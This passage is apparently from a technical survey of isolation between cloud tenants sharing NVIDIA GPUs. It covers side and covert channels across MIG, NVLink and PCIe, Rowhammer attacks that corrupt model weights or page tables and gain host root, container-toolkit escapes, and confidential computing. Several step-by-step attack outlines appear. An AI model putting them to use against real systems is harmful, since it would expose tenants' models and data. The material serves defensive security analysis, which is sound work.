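NVIDIA's other reason is stronger. The side channels reveal which model a tenant runs and roughly how much text it processes, but not the text or the weights, and some tenants will not mind that. However, the covert channel is not "coarse-grained", since it can carry an exact copy of a key. Much of the disagreement is about what MIG guarantees. *PAGE404* does not break MIG's guarantee if it is only that tenants cannot read each other's memory, but does if MIG also guarantees that one tenant cannot affect another, as NVIDIA has told cloud providers.

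### Defences and their cost

The most reliable fix is to stop sharing the structure that leaks, but this usually requires new hardware. Tenants and providers can also add noise or watch for attacks.

| Defence | Who has to act | Leak it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the TLB among tenants | GPU maker | Last-level TLB | New hardware; a smaller TLB for each tenant |
| Empty the TLB after every turn | NVIDIA, in the vGPU software | TLB between virtual machines | Programs reread page tables in every turn |
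| Fix each instance's share of PCIe bandwidth | GPU maker | PCIe link | Tenants cannot use idle bandwidth |
| Divide the migration counters among instances | GPU maker | Counters on the GH200 | New hardware; fewer counters for each instance |
| Watch the TLB from a spare instance and disrupt attacks | Provider | TLB between MIG instances | One instance and extra power |
| Issue random barriers from a second instance | Tenant | Memory barriers | Rent for the second instance |
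| Combine many short kernels into fewer long ones | Tenant | Memory barriers | Substantial programming work |

Dividing the counters looks fairly practical. The GH200 has eight sets, and MIG normally allows up to seven instances, so each instance could have its own set. However, a set's 32 counters can track only 64 MB of host memory at a time, compared with 512 MB for all 256. Some programs would then wait longer for the GPU to move their busiest pages.

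The driver is harder to divide. Nazaraliyev and colleagues warn that even if NVIDIA offered vGPU on the GH200, giving each tenant a separate guest driver, the delays might move to the vGPU software on the host. They cite *MIGraine*, by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, which reports a leak through page faults between MIG instances even when each belongs to a separate vGPU.

Zhang and colleagues built and tested the spare-instance defence. It disrupted their covert channel without slowing another tenant's training job, which took about 79 minutes with or without the defence. But it reduces what the provider can sell. A provider that splits an A100 into two 3g instances, for example, would have to give one tenant a smaller instance to make room for the defence.

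For time-sliced virtual machines, emptying the TLB after each turn would stop this attack on existing hardware. Jin and colleagues doubt that providers would accept the slowdown, but they did not measure it. With turns of only a few milliseconds, the slowdown could be large for graphics programs. A provider could empty the TLB only for customers who ask for it. Tenants can also time their own memory reads and pause or move their work if last-level TLB misses become unusually frequent, but this would warn them only after an attack had begun.

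Adding noise is the weakest approach. Gu and colleagues suggest issuing random barriers from a second instance but do not report how well this works. Their tests with other busy programs suggest that modest noise would slow an attacker without stopping it. Putting the extra barriers in the victim's main program would avoid renting another instance, but barriers slow memory operations much more inside the instance that issues them. Combining kernels is also difficult, because many AI programs depend on closed-source NVIDIA libraries.

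To defend against attacks that infer answer length, a tenant who serves a language model can process several prompts together, which adds less overhead. Busy services already do this for efficiency. A service with few users would have to make some of them wait, and the attacker could still try to identify the model.

Miao and colleagues note that keeping the memory clock constant would close that channel but increase power use when the GPU is idle. Few providers are likely to consider this worthwhile to stop a leak of half a bit per second.

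If a tenant's activity is sensitive, the provider can avoid these trade-offs by giving that tenant a whole GPU in a virtual machine. No other tenant then uses its TLBs, caches, counters, memory clock or driver. However, this leaves capacity idle, which is the problem the provider divided the GPU to solve, and other tenants may still use the same links between GPUs.

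## Information leaks between GPUs over shared links

Tenant C rents all of GPU 6, so leaks between MIG instances on one GPU do not affect C. But A's and B's GPUs connect to C's over PCIe and NVLink, and all of these GPUs use the host's memory. Researchers have spied on one GPU from another in two ways, which need different defences.

Some attacks need P2P access to the victim's GPU. The attacker stores its own data in that GPU's memory and reads it from another GPU to see how the victim's work affects the cache. Blocking P2P between tenants stops these attacks. Other attacks need only a shared link, because the attacker watches how the victim's traffic affects the link. The provider has to give each tenant separate links or hide the effect to stop those attacks.

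### Watching a cache from another GPU

In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the first cache attack between GPUs. They used a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs and direct NVLinks between them. Dutta and colleagues (2023) published an expanded version of the paper.

The attack depends on where the hardware caches data that one GPU reads from another. The researchers timed such reads and found that a repeated read was faster than the first, but still slower than a read from the reader's own DRAM. The data was therefore in the L2 cache of the GPU that held the memory, not the one that asked for it. The P100's L2 cache has 2,048 sets, each with room for 16 blocks of 128 bytes. A program on GPU 1 can watch one of those sets on GPU 0 as follows:

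1. It asks CUDA for memory on GPU 0 and turns on P2P access from GPU 1. Neither request needs special rights.
2. It times reads to find 16 addresses that belong in the same cache set.
3. It watches the set from GPU 1 as in the TLB attacks: it fills the set with its own data, waits for the victim to run, and times its reads again.

The attacker never runs a program on GPU 0 or reads the victim's data, so access isolation holds throughout.

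The researchers watched 256 cache sets and correctly identified which of six sample programs the victim was running in 99.91% of 7,200 tests. They could also estimate the size of a small neural network from the average number of cache misses, which rose from 5,653 when its hidden layer had 64 neurons to 10,197 when it had 512. The machine was otherwise idle during these tests, and other programs on GPU 0 would add noise.

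The cache carried 3.95 megabytes per second as a covert channel, with a 1.3% error rate. That is about a thousand times the speed of the TLB channel between MIG instances. Sending 140 GB of model weights at that rate would take about ten hours, not counting error correction. This could be a practical way to steal a large model, although the attacker would still need a cooperating program on the victim's side.

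#### Why blocking P2P works and dividing the GPU does not

If B has a virtual machine with GPUs 4 and 5, B fails at the first step because it cannot allocate memory on GPU 6, which its guest does not have. B could rewrite its driver to send requests to GPU 6 anyway, but ACS, the IOMMU and the NVLink partition would block them. Without those controls, B could read C's weights directly and would have little reason to watch the cache.

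The attack is more relevant when tenants share an operating system and driver, as they do with containers. If B's container can open every GPU on the server, the driver will let B allocate memory on GPU 6, though it will still protect C's data. The provider should therefore give each container only the device files for its own GPUs.

Dutta and colleagues consider limiting remote memory allocation impractical because most multi-GPU programs depend on it. This is a good argument against a total ban, but a provider only needs to block access between tenants. A tenant with two GPUs can still use P2P between them.

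MIG was designed to separate programs that run on the same GPU, whereas these reads arrive from another GPU. The P100 does not have MIG, and Dutta and colleagues argue that even on newer GPUs its partitions could not separate remote reads that arrive over NVLink. Turning on MIG still stops the attack, but only because NVIDIA then disables P2P between GPUs.

### Congestion and traffic counters on NVLink

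An attacker can time the link instead of the cache. In *Beyond the Bridge*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024) ran two programs on a pair of V100s. One repeatedly copied 256 bytes over NVLink, and each copy took about 28,000 clock cycles when the other program was idle and 68,000 when it was copying data too. This gave a covert channel of 45.5 kbps with a 3.22% error rate. Four scientific programs also produced visibly different patterns of delay, but the researchers did not test how reliably a classifier could tell them apart.

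Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) carried out a much larger study in *NVBleed*. They tested pairs of GPUs joined by one NVLink in a DGX-1 with P100s, and pairs joined by three in Google Cloud machines with V100s. Both systems connect GPUs directly, without NVSwitches.

They found two signals. The first was delay, as in the earlier study. Even a 4-byte copy by one program made another program's copy take over 10% longer. The second came from the performance counters that NVIDIA provides to help programmers find bottlenecks. Some NVLink counters include only a program's own traffic, but others add up the traffic of every program that uses the link. A spy can read these totals to learn how much data the victim is moving, when, and in which direction.

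In 2019, NVIDIA added a driver option that lets an administrator restrict access to the counters. This helps when the provider controls the driver, but a tenant with its own virtual machine can install an older version.

#### Covert channels

The sender either copied data over the link or stayed idle, as in the PCIe channel between MIG instances. The table gives the fastest result for each machine and signal:

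| Machine | Signal | Speed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 | Delay | 60.71 kbps | 1.86% |
| Google Cloud | Delay | 70.59 kbps | 4.78% |
| DGX-1 | Counters | 1.39 kbps | 8.80% |
| Google Cloud | Counters | 1.88 kbps | 7.50% |

The Google Cloud machine no longer leads once error correction is included. By the capacity formula in the previous section, the two delay channels could deliver about 51 kbps on Google Cloud and 53 kbps on the DGX-1. The counters are much slower because NVIDIA's profiling software takes a long time to read them. However, the sender and receiver also used the counters to synchronize before each message, so two programs without access to them would need another way to synchronize.

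#### Identifying the victim's program

In the main side-channel test, the victim ran one of 18 programs: eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks in training. The spy monitored one of the NVLinks that the victim used. The scores below are for the best classifier in each case, on a scale where 100% means no missed or false identifications:

| GPUs the victim used | DGX-1, delay only | DGX-1, delay and counters | Google Cloud, delay only | Google Cloud, delay and counters |
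|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.69% | 92.22% | 96.77% | 97.78% |
| 4 | 88.04% | 95.43% | 89.17% | 88.60% |
| 8 | 82.27% | 90.91% | 73.41% | 85.40% |

Each score comes from about 180 test traces, ten for each program, so differences of a point or two mean little. The neural networks were small or well-known image models, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50. The results do not show how well the attack would work against a large language model like tenant A's.

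In a second test, the spy tried to identify which of 50 characters the victim was drawing on two V100s with Blender, a 3D graphics program. The spy scored 86.86% using delays alone and 91.56% using both delays and counters. Every character had the same background and camera angle, which made the task easier than it would be with an ordinary user's scenes.

The delay attacks needed P2P on these machines, though they did not need access to the victim's cache. A direct NVLink joins only two GPUs, so the spy had to copy data between the same two GPUs as the victim, which blocking P2P between tenants would have prevented. *NVBleed* rules out direct contention between virtual machines for this reason, so its evidence for a leak without P2P comes mainly from the counters.

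### The test between two virtual machines

To test that case, the researchers rented a Google Cloud machine with four V100s and used KVM to split it into two virtual machines. The victim had GPUs 0 and 1, and the spy had GPUs 2 and 3. An NVLink still joined GPU 1 to GPU 2, although neither program sent data over it.

The victim again used Blender, which moved data between GPUs 0 and 1. The spy read the counter for incoming NVLink data on GPU 2 and saw a pattern that varied with the character. The pattern did not show the full traffic between the victim's GPUs, but a classifier identified the character with a score of 88.57%. Random guessing would have been right 2% of the time.

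*NVBleed* describes this as an attack between virtual machines on Google Cloud, but the researchers set up the boundary between them by dividing a machine they had rented, and they left the link between the two halves in place. The test therefore does not show that Google leaves such links active between customers.

It is also unclear why the counter changed. The victim's data never crossed the link to GPU 2, and *NVBleed* does not explain how a counter there could register that transfer. Nor does it report repeating the test with that link turned off, which would have shown whether the link was responsible. The spy also recorded delays in its own work, so some of the score may come from other hardware that both virtual machines shared.

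A provider could have disabled the link. Kardashevskiy (2019), in *powerpc/powernv*, proposed a Linux change for IBM servers that disables chosen NVLinks on V100s. Once the host disables a link, only a bus reset can restore it. The change follows a procedure from an NVIDIA guide to isolating P100 and V100 NVLinks on multi-tenant systems, so a method for isolating the links existed for both GPU models in *NVBleed* years before that study.

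#### Limiting the leak in software

Weaker restrictions on the counters did not help much. When the spy could read them only once a second, it still identified characters with a score above 40%. With the counters blocked completely, a spy that could time its own copies over the victim's link scored above 83%. Removing precise clocks would affect ordinary programs too, and an attacker can build a substitute clock. Separating the links is a better defence because it removes the traffic that the spy measures.

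### Does the leak cross an NVLink partition?

NVIDIA states in its instructions for dividing a rack that "NVLinks are not shared across different partitions" and that each link belongs to one tenant. In a 2019 presentation, it similarly promised "complete isolation" of GPUs and NVLinks for virtual machines on its DGX servers.

*NVBleed* does not contradict either statement. The machines tested had no NVSwitches or NVLink partitions, and in the test between virtual machines, a link connected one tenant's GPU to the other's. The paper leaves NVSwitch systems to future work.

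On the example server, A and B have separate NVLink partitions. A's traffic uses only the links to GPUs 0 to 3, and B's uses only the links to GPUs 4 and 5. No link carries both tenants' traffic, so B cannot create the congestion that *NVBleed* measured. But both tenants' data passes through the same four switches. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that the eight GPUs on a B300 server share only two switches.

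NVIDIA designed these switches to let all the GPUs communicate at full speed, so one tenant should not use up another's bandwidth. Small delays inside a switch could still reveal activity. An experiment to find out would need several parts:

1. The researchers put A and B in separate virtual machines, activate their partitions and confirm from the switches' routing tables that no route connects them.
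2. B times small copies between GPUs 4 and 5 and reads its own NVLink counters. Meanwhile, A switches at random between heavy NVLink traffic and none.
3. They repeat the test while A keeps its GPUs and host memory equally busy without using NVLink. If B sees the same signal, the switches are not the cause.
4. They run both programs on the same pair of GPUs in one partition. If B cannot detect the known leak there, its measurements are too weak for a negative result in step 2 to mean anything.
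5. If B does detect A across the partitions, they test whether B can learn anything useful, such as which model A is training.

The experiment should also include a tenant like C, whose GPU has a partition to itself. C has no NVLink transfers to time, but the spy in *NVBleed* saw changes in a counter for a link that carried none of the victim's data. On a rack, researchers should also test multicast, which lets a GPU send the same data to several others at once. All partitions share 1,024 multicast groups. The administrator sets a fixed limit for each partition, so one tenant probably can't use up another's share, but the hardware behind the groups might still leak information.

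*NVBleed* reports no response from NVIDIA. The closest is NVIDIA's reply to *PAGE404*, a later study that shared three researchers with *NVBleed*. The company said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. This describes how NVIDIA expects providers to set up their systems. It does not show that a partition hides all activity, and it does not protect tenants whose provider leaves the links connected.

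### Leaks that remain when the GPU links are separate

GPUs also share the path to the host. *NVBleed* cites a 2021 study, *Invisible Probe*, that used congestion on PCIe to spy across GPUs, network cards and drives. ACS does not prevent this kind of leak. It may add to the congestion, because redirection sends B's transfers between its own GPUs up a PCIe link that C may also use.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a leak that needs neither NVLink nor P2P. The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads the attacker's own buffer in host memory and times each read. When a victim on another GPU writes to host memory, the two GPUs compete for the same memory controller, and the attacker's reads slow down.

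The delay depends on how many different pages the victim writes to, as well as how much data it sends. At 4 GB/s, a victim that kept reusing a small area had almost no effect, while one that wrote across a large area added about 80 nanoseconds to each read. This is probably because the IOMMU stores only a limited number of recent translations. When a victim uses many pages, the IOMMU has to keep reading its tables from host memory, which adds to the competition. The signal disappeared when the researchers turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on. A provider can't turn off the IOMMU as a defence, because it keeps one tenant's DMA out of another's memory.

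As a covert channel, this worked reliably at only 20 to 50 bits per second, so sending a 256-bit key would take 5 to 13 seconds.

The side channel can also reveal the length of a language model's answers, but only under certain conditions. The researchers used models that kept some data in host memory and so wrote to it throughout each answer. The attacker measured how long this activity lasted and could rank answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. When the models ended their answers on their own, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The attack could separate requests only when they were at least about two seconds apart, and with the three larger models it succeeded in six of nine runs. The memory system also had to be busy, although the attacker could create that load.

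When a model's refusals were short, the attacker could sometimes tell whether it had refused a request. This worked in two of three runs with Qwen2.5-14B, but not with Mistral-7B, which usually answered such requests at full length. A common serving setup, vLLM with the LMCache add-on, showed no measurable leak because it wrote to host memory in short bursts. Tenant C, which keeps its whole model in GPU memory, would probably also be hard to spy on this way.

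Song and colleagues showed that the signal passes between processes, containers and user accounts. They did not test virtual machines, but two virtual machines whose memory is on the same controller would still compete for it.

The researchers tested two defences, and with either one the attacker did no better than guessing. Footprint flattening hides differences in how many pages the victim's transfers touch. The other defence places the two tenants on different memory controllers. On a server with two processors, a victim on the attacker's controller added 336 nanoseconds to each read, compared with 0.3 for a victim on the other controller. But a server like that can separate only two groups of tenants, so the five tenants on the example server could not each have their own controller.

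## Corrupted memory, software flaws and confidential computing

Timing leaks let tenant D infer what tenant E is doing, but not read E's memory. Access isolation fails if D can change E's data without addressing it, or can take over the software that assigns memory to tenants. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks on NVIDIA GPUs. Confidential computing targets the second problem by reducing how much of the provider's software a tenant has to trust.

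### How Rowhammer flips bits

DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. Opening a row slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program opens the same rows thousands of times between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row may flip, an effect called Rowhammer.

Page tables can't prevent tenant D from flipping a bit in tenant E's memory, because D reads only its own pages and the memory management unit correctly allows every read.

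Memory makers have added a defence that detects rows a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed how to get around it on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that some clouds rent out. The defence could track only 16 rows in each bank. Access patterns with 17 or more rows consistently caused bit flips because the extra rows acted as decoys, while patterns with 16 or fewer caused none.

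Decoys take up time, so the attacker also has to open rows quickly. On the A6000, the memory refreshes each row about every 22 milliseconds. A simple single-threaded program could open rows about 100,000 times in that period, or roughly 4,200 times each for a pattern of 24 rows. With many threads, the researchers reached nearly 500,000, or about 20,800 per row. Hu, Brown and colleagues later found in *GDDRHammer* that weak bits on this GPU model typically flip after about 11,000 openings, more than the simple program could have achieved.

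### GPUHammer: damaging another tenant's model

GPUHammer caused eight flips in the four banks that the researchers tested. Suppose D and E take turns on an A6000, and D wants to damage E's model:

1. D hammers its own memory until it finds a bit that flips reliably.
2. D frees the block that contains this bit but keeps the rows around it.
3. E's program loads its model and receives the freed block.
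4. During its own turns, D hammers the surrounding rows, and the bit flips in one of E's weights.

One bit flip can be enough because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit weight has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent and ten for its fraction. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and overwhelms the values around it.

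Lin and colleagues tested four of their bit flips on five image-recognition models. Two landed in that exponent bit and reduced accuracy from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The other two landed in the fraction and had almost no effect. The attacker didn't need to choose a particular weight, because eight attempts at random positions with one of the damaging flips were enough to destroy nearly all of the models' accuracy.

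The experiment ran separate programs in turns on one GPU, as two tenants would, but it depended on a memory manager called RAPIDS, which immediately gives freed memory to the next program that requests it. CUDA's ordinary allocator waits longer before reusing memory, and the researchers left it for future work. The test shows that one program can corrupt another's data, but an attacker in a commercial cloud would find it harder to get the victim's data into the right place in memory.

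A model that suddenly gets everything wrong attracts attention. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) considers a subtler attack, which flips one bit in the part of the KV cache that the serving program vLLM reuses for prompts with the same opening. The attacker aims to make the answers wrong but still coherent, so that nobody suspects a fault, and doesn't need to read or change the weights or the prompts.

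### From one flipped bit to all of memory

GPU page tables are in the same DRAM as ordinary data, which makes them a much more valuable target than weights. Three attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, exploited this on the A6000.

The attacker has to corrupt an entry in one of their own page tables so that it points to another of their page tables. The attacker's program can then edit that second table with ordinary writes and map any page of GPU memory, including another tenant's.

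The difficult part is getting a page table next to memory that the attacker can hammer. In the *GPUBreach* experiments, Lin and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver puts page tables in 2 MB regions, the first of which is far from users' data. Once that region is full, the driver takes new ones from the same pool as ordinary data. With 2 MB pages, the attacker would have to allocate 256 GB to fill a region, because it holds 131,072 entries of 16 bytes each. The researchers found a way to make the driver use 4 KB pages instead. These need 8-byte entries, so a full region covers only 1 GB.

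The attack worked between programs of different users taking turns on one GPU. The attacker stole secret keys from NVIDIA's cuPQC encryption library and copied a language model's weights. The attacker also changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that many AI programs use for matrix calculations. This cut the accuracy of five image models to about 0.1% and changed their running time by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not have revealed the cause, because the weights were intact.

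#### Taking over the host

Page-table entries can also point to host memory, so an attacker who controls them can read and write all of it if the IOMMU is off. Hu and colleagues did this in 63 seconds on average, starting from an ordinary user's program. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge does much the same and that the IOMMU is often off by default. Both attacks targeted the host rather than another tenant's program, but an attacker who controls the host also controls every container on it.

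The IOMMU limits the GPU to host memory that the driver has set aside for it, but GPUBreach still gained control of the host, because the driver trusted what it found there:

1. The GPU's management firmware sends messages to the driver through a queue in this shared memory. Each message includes a number that indicates how many queue entries it fills.
2. The driver copies the message into a buffer with room for 16 entries, without checking the number.
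3. The attacker uses the GPU to change the number to 17 and supplies the extra entry.
4. The extra entry overwrites pointers stored just after the buffer.
5. The driver follows one of those pointers and writes a value of the attacker's choice to an address of the attacker's choice.
6. The attacker uses this write to give their own program root rights.

The IOMMU worked correctly throughout, but it can't determine whether the driver will handle the data safely. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted and check it before use.

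As with other driver flaws, a virtual machine with a passthrough GPU would confine this attack to the attacker's own guest, but a container would not.

### Error correction and its limits

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. On the A6000, ECC can correct one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised users to turn ECC on, and ECC stopped all the attacks described so far. Many users leave it off because it takes up about 6% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. Lin and colleagues report in *GPUBreach* that two cloud providers rented out such GPUs with ECC off by default.

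ECC worked mainly because the attacks produced few flips, so two rarely landed in the same block. GPUThor, which the same University of Toronto group published in August 2026, produces far more. Earlier attacks opened every row in the pattern about equally often, including the decoys. GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to the target and uses the decoys mainly when the memory is about to check for an attack. This caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, and about 378,000 on an A5000.

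With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found so many flips across four banks on each of four GPU models that 387 blocks had two flips and two blocks had three. They then turned ECC on and attacked the A6000 again, and each kind of error helped the attacker in a different way.

Two bit flips cause an error that ECC detects but can't correct, and the GPU stops all running programs until someone resets it. The A6000 averaged one such error every 1.02 hours of hammering, or 23.5 a day. If each repair takes 0.3 hours, the GPU is out of service for 0.3 ÷ (1.02 + 0.3), or about 23% of the time. The GPU also takes around 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, which can use the corrupted page-table entry during that time. This was long enough to gain root access on a host with its IOMMU off.

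ECC can misread three bit flips as a single flip elsewhere in the block. It then changes a bit that was right and reports no uncorrectable error, so the program continues with bad data. The researchers found one such error that they could exploit on the A6000 with ECC on. It gave them root privileges even with the IOMMU on, because nothing interrupted the rest of the GPUBreach attack.

The ECC attacks took about four days of preparation, then less than two minutes to gain control of the GPU's memory. The researchers demonstrated them with a single user on the machine, not between tenants.

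A tenant with a whole GPU could also use the crashes to harm the provider. Each bank has eight spare rows, and every uncorrectable error uses one up. The A6000 ran out of spare rows in one bank within 18 hours and then reported that it was due for replacement.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000 | Main result | Who was the victim? | ECC | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | Another program sharing the GPU | Off | Not relevant |
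| GDDRHammer | 758 | Read and wrote all GPU and host memory | The host | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Stole keys and weights; gained root on the host | Other programs and the host | Off | On |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashed the GPU; gained root on the host | The host | On | On for the three-flip attack |

NVIDIA responded to GPUThor with new guidance in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources among researchers, NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer presents it as sufficient alone. Administrators should also turn on the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share a GPU. A driver update can't fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November 2026 as the attack code's release date, so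 providers should assume attackers can now obtain it.

Error monitoring also has limits. Lin and colleagues note that three-flip errors do not trigger row replacement, and that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrected errors.

### Does the memory type or MIG protect a tenant?

Nobody in these studies flipped a bit on a GPU like those in the example server. All the successful attacks were on workstation cards of NVIDIA's Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory. GDDRHammer worked on 16 of 17 A6000s but on none of eight cards from the newer Ada generation. GPUHammer failed on an A100 and GPUThor failed on an A30, which both use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), like the H100. GPUThor also failed on the A10, the GPU that Microsoft divides among virtual machines.

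These failures are reassuring but don't prove that HBM is safe. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which HBM2, an older type of chip, flipped bits after about 20,000 openings. The A100's defences may have resisted only the particular patterns they tried. HBM chips in recent GPUs also have their own error correction, which corrects single flips and may hide them from researchers. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature turn it on automatically. GPUThor, a stronger attack, defeated the A6000's ECC only a year after NVIDIA had recommended it, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on error correction.

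MIG should prevent attacks like GPUHammer. Lin and colleagues explain in *GPUHammer* that MIG gives each instance separate memory channels, so two tenants never have data in the same DRAM bank. An attacker could therefore hammer only rows in their own instance.

The page-table attacks are harder to rule out. D would corrupt its own page table, which might also be in D's part of the memory, and then write the address of E's data into it. NVIDIA's description of MIG leaves this case open, and Lin and colleagues list the effect of MIG on GPUBreach as unknown. Time-sliced vGPUs incidentally block the published version, because NVIDIA turns off unified memory when several vGPUs share a GPU and the attack needs unified memory to obtain small pages.

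The remaining risk on the example server therefore comes mostly from future attacks. A provider that rents out shares of an A6000 is at risk now and should give each untrusted tenant a whole card in a virtual machine.

### When trusted software has a flaw

An attacker who takes over the software that assigns memory can reach another tenant's data without corrupting memory. Suppose tenants D and E have containers and separate MIG instances on GPU 7. If D gains root rights on the host, D can start a new program with access to E's instance, read E's model from the host's storage, or copy data out of E's running program. D now controls the MIG settings, which the hardware continues to follow.

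Two flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit gave attackers this kind of control. The toolkit makes a GPU's device files and driver libraries available inside a container. Part of it runs with root privileges on the host while the container starts, before the container's restrictions fully apply. The cloud security company Wiz found both flaws. To exploit either one, an attacker only had to get the provider to run a container image the attacker had prepared.

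CVE-2024-0132, which NVIDIA disclosed in September 2024, was a timing error in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. A malicious image could change where a file path led after the toolkit had checked it but before the toolkit used it, causing the toolkit to attach the host's whole file system to the container. The attacker could only read those files, but could also connect to the control socket of the host's container software and use it to start a new container with full rights. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and the company issued another in early 2025 under CVE-2025-23359.

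CVE-2025-23266, from July 2025, was even simpler to exploit, and Wiz needed an image definition of only three lines. One of the toolkit's setup programs ran on the host and inherited environment variables from the container image. These could include LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load an extra library into a program before it starts. An attacker could put a malicious library in the image and set LD_PRELOAD to point to it, and the setup program would run the attacker's code as root.

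Running each tenant's containers in a separate virtual machine would have confined both escapes to D's own guest. If a provider puts several customers' containers in the same virtual machine, an escape exposes all of those customers.

Virtual machines also need trusted software. In July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23284, a flaw in the Virtual GPU Manager, the host component of its vGPU software. A malicious guest could make the manager write past the end of a buffer. NVIDIA said the possible results included code execution, higher privileges, and the disclosure or alteration of data.

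| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What the attacker could gain | Would a virtual machine for each tenant contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A container image that the host would run | The host's files, then root on the host | Yes |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A container image that the host would run | Root on the host | Yes |
| CVE-2025-23284 | A guest with a vGPU | Possibly code execution in the Virtual GPU Manager | No, because the flaw is in software outside the guest |

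NVIDIA's bulletin lists possible results of the vGPU flaw but doesn't describe anyone using it against another tenant, so it is weaker evidence than a working attack. The flaw still shows why a virtual machine with part of a GPU is less well isolated than one with a whole GPU. Ordinary passthrough doesn't use the Virtual GPU Manager, so the flaw would not have exposed tenants A, B and C.

### Confidential computing

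Confidential computing tries to protect a tenant even if an attacker controls the hypervisor or the provider is dishonest. It runs the tenant's work in a trusted execution environment, an area that other software on the machine can't read or alter. Wang and Oswald use the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware, firmware and software that this protection depends on. A flaw in any part of the trusted computing base can defeat the protection, so designers try to keep the base small.

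The H100 was NVIDIA's first GPU with confidential computing. This feature works with a confidential virtual machine, which AMD and Intel processors can create. The processor encrypts that machine's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it.

Suppose tenant C wants to protect its model in this way on GPU 6:

1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine for C and assigns GPU 6 to it in confidential mode.
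2. C's driver and the GPU authenticate each other's messages and agree on encryption keys that the host doesn't know.
3. C asks the processor and the GPU for attestation reports. Each device signs its report with a key that its manufacturer can vouch for.
4. C compares the firmware versions and settings in the reports with values the manufacturers have approved. If anything is wrong, C stops before sending any data.
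5. C's driver encrypts the weights and puts them in a buffer in ordinary host memory. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them in its own protected memory.
6. If the host tries to read that memory over PCIe, the GPU blocks the request.

The last step removes the access that the host keeps in ordinary passthrough and blocks P2P reads from tenant B's GPUs, even if the provider has left the direct PCIe route open. The buffer in step 5 adds work to every copy, so programs that move a lot of data between the host and the GPU slow down most.

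On the H100, data is encrypted as it crosses PCIe but not while it is in the GPU's HBM, although Wang and Oswald list memory encryption among the features of NVIDIA's design. To protect data in HBM, NVIDIA relies on access controls and on the difficulty of attaching a probe to memory inside the GPU's package.

#### Transfers between GPUs

A tenant with several GPUs also needs P2P transfers to be confidential. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 can't encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware. NVIDIA's solution, Protected PCIe, assigns all the GPUs and all four NVSwitches in an eight-GPU server to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts data between the processor and the GPUs but not NVLink traffic. No other tenant uses the switches, and the tenant can check attestation reports from both the switches and the GPUs.

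On the example server, this means tenant A couldn't have confidential NVLink transfers among GPUs 0 to 3 while B and C used the others. A would have to rent the whole server. C needs only one GPU, so it can use confidential mode without NVLink.

NVIDIA added hardware encryption for NVLink in the Blackwell generation. The sending GPU encrypts the data and the receiving GPU decrypts it, so the switches carry only encrypted traffic. This reduces how much a tenant must trust the switches and the software that configures them. But encryption doesn't hide when data moves or how much moves, so it would not stop the traffic measurements in *NVBleed*.

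#### MIG and confidential computing

NVIDIA designed the H100's version of MIG to support confidential computing, so that a protected virtual machine could use one instance instead of a whole GPU. In *Behind Bars*, Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA released the driver for a single confidential GPU in February 2024 and the driver for several in February 2025. NVIDIA had not released one for MIG when they wrote the paper. Until a provider can offer confidential computing on MIG instances, D and E cannot both have it on GPU 7, and each would have to pay for a whole GPU.

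Such a driver would also make the cache leaks between MIG instances more important. NVIDIA's confidential computing documents describe cache side channels as mitigated, but Gu and colleagues could not test that claim with MIG and confidential computing both enabled.

#### What confidential computing leaves exposed

The provider still controls whether the tenant's work runs. It can stop the virtual machine, reset the GPU or refuse to deliver data, and encryption doesn't prevent any of these.

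The host can also observe some activity from outside. *GPUBreach*, by Lin and colleagues, cites research showing that the metadata accompanying each message in the queues between the driver and a confidential GPU leaks information.

Tenants also have to trust the manufacturers. Wang and Oswald point out that the security of these environments is hard to prove rigorously, unlike that of purely cryptographic methods. Even a correct attestation report can't rule out a flaw in the GPU's signed firmware. Confidential mode gives one tenant the whole GPU, so no neighbour can use Rowhammer against that tenant's memory, but Lin and colleagues list the mode's effect on GPUBreach as unknown.

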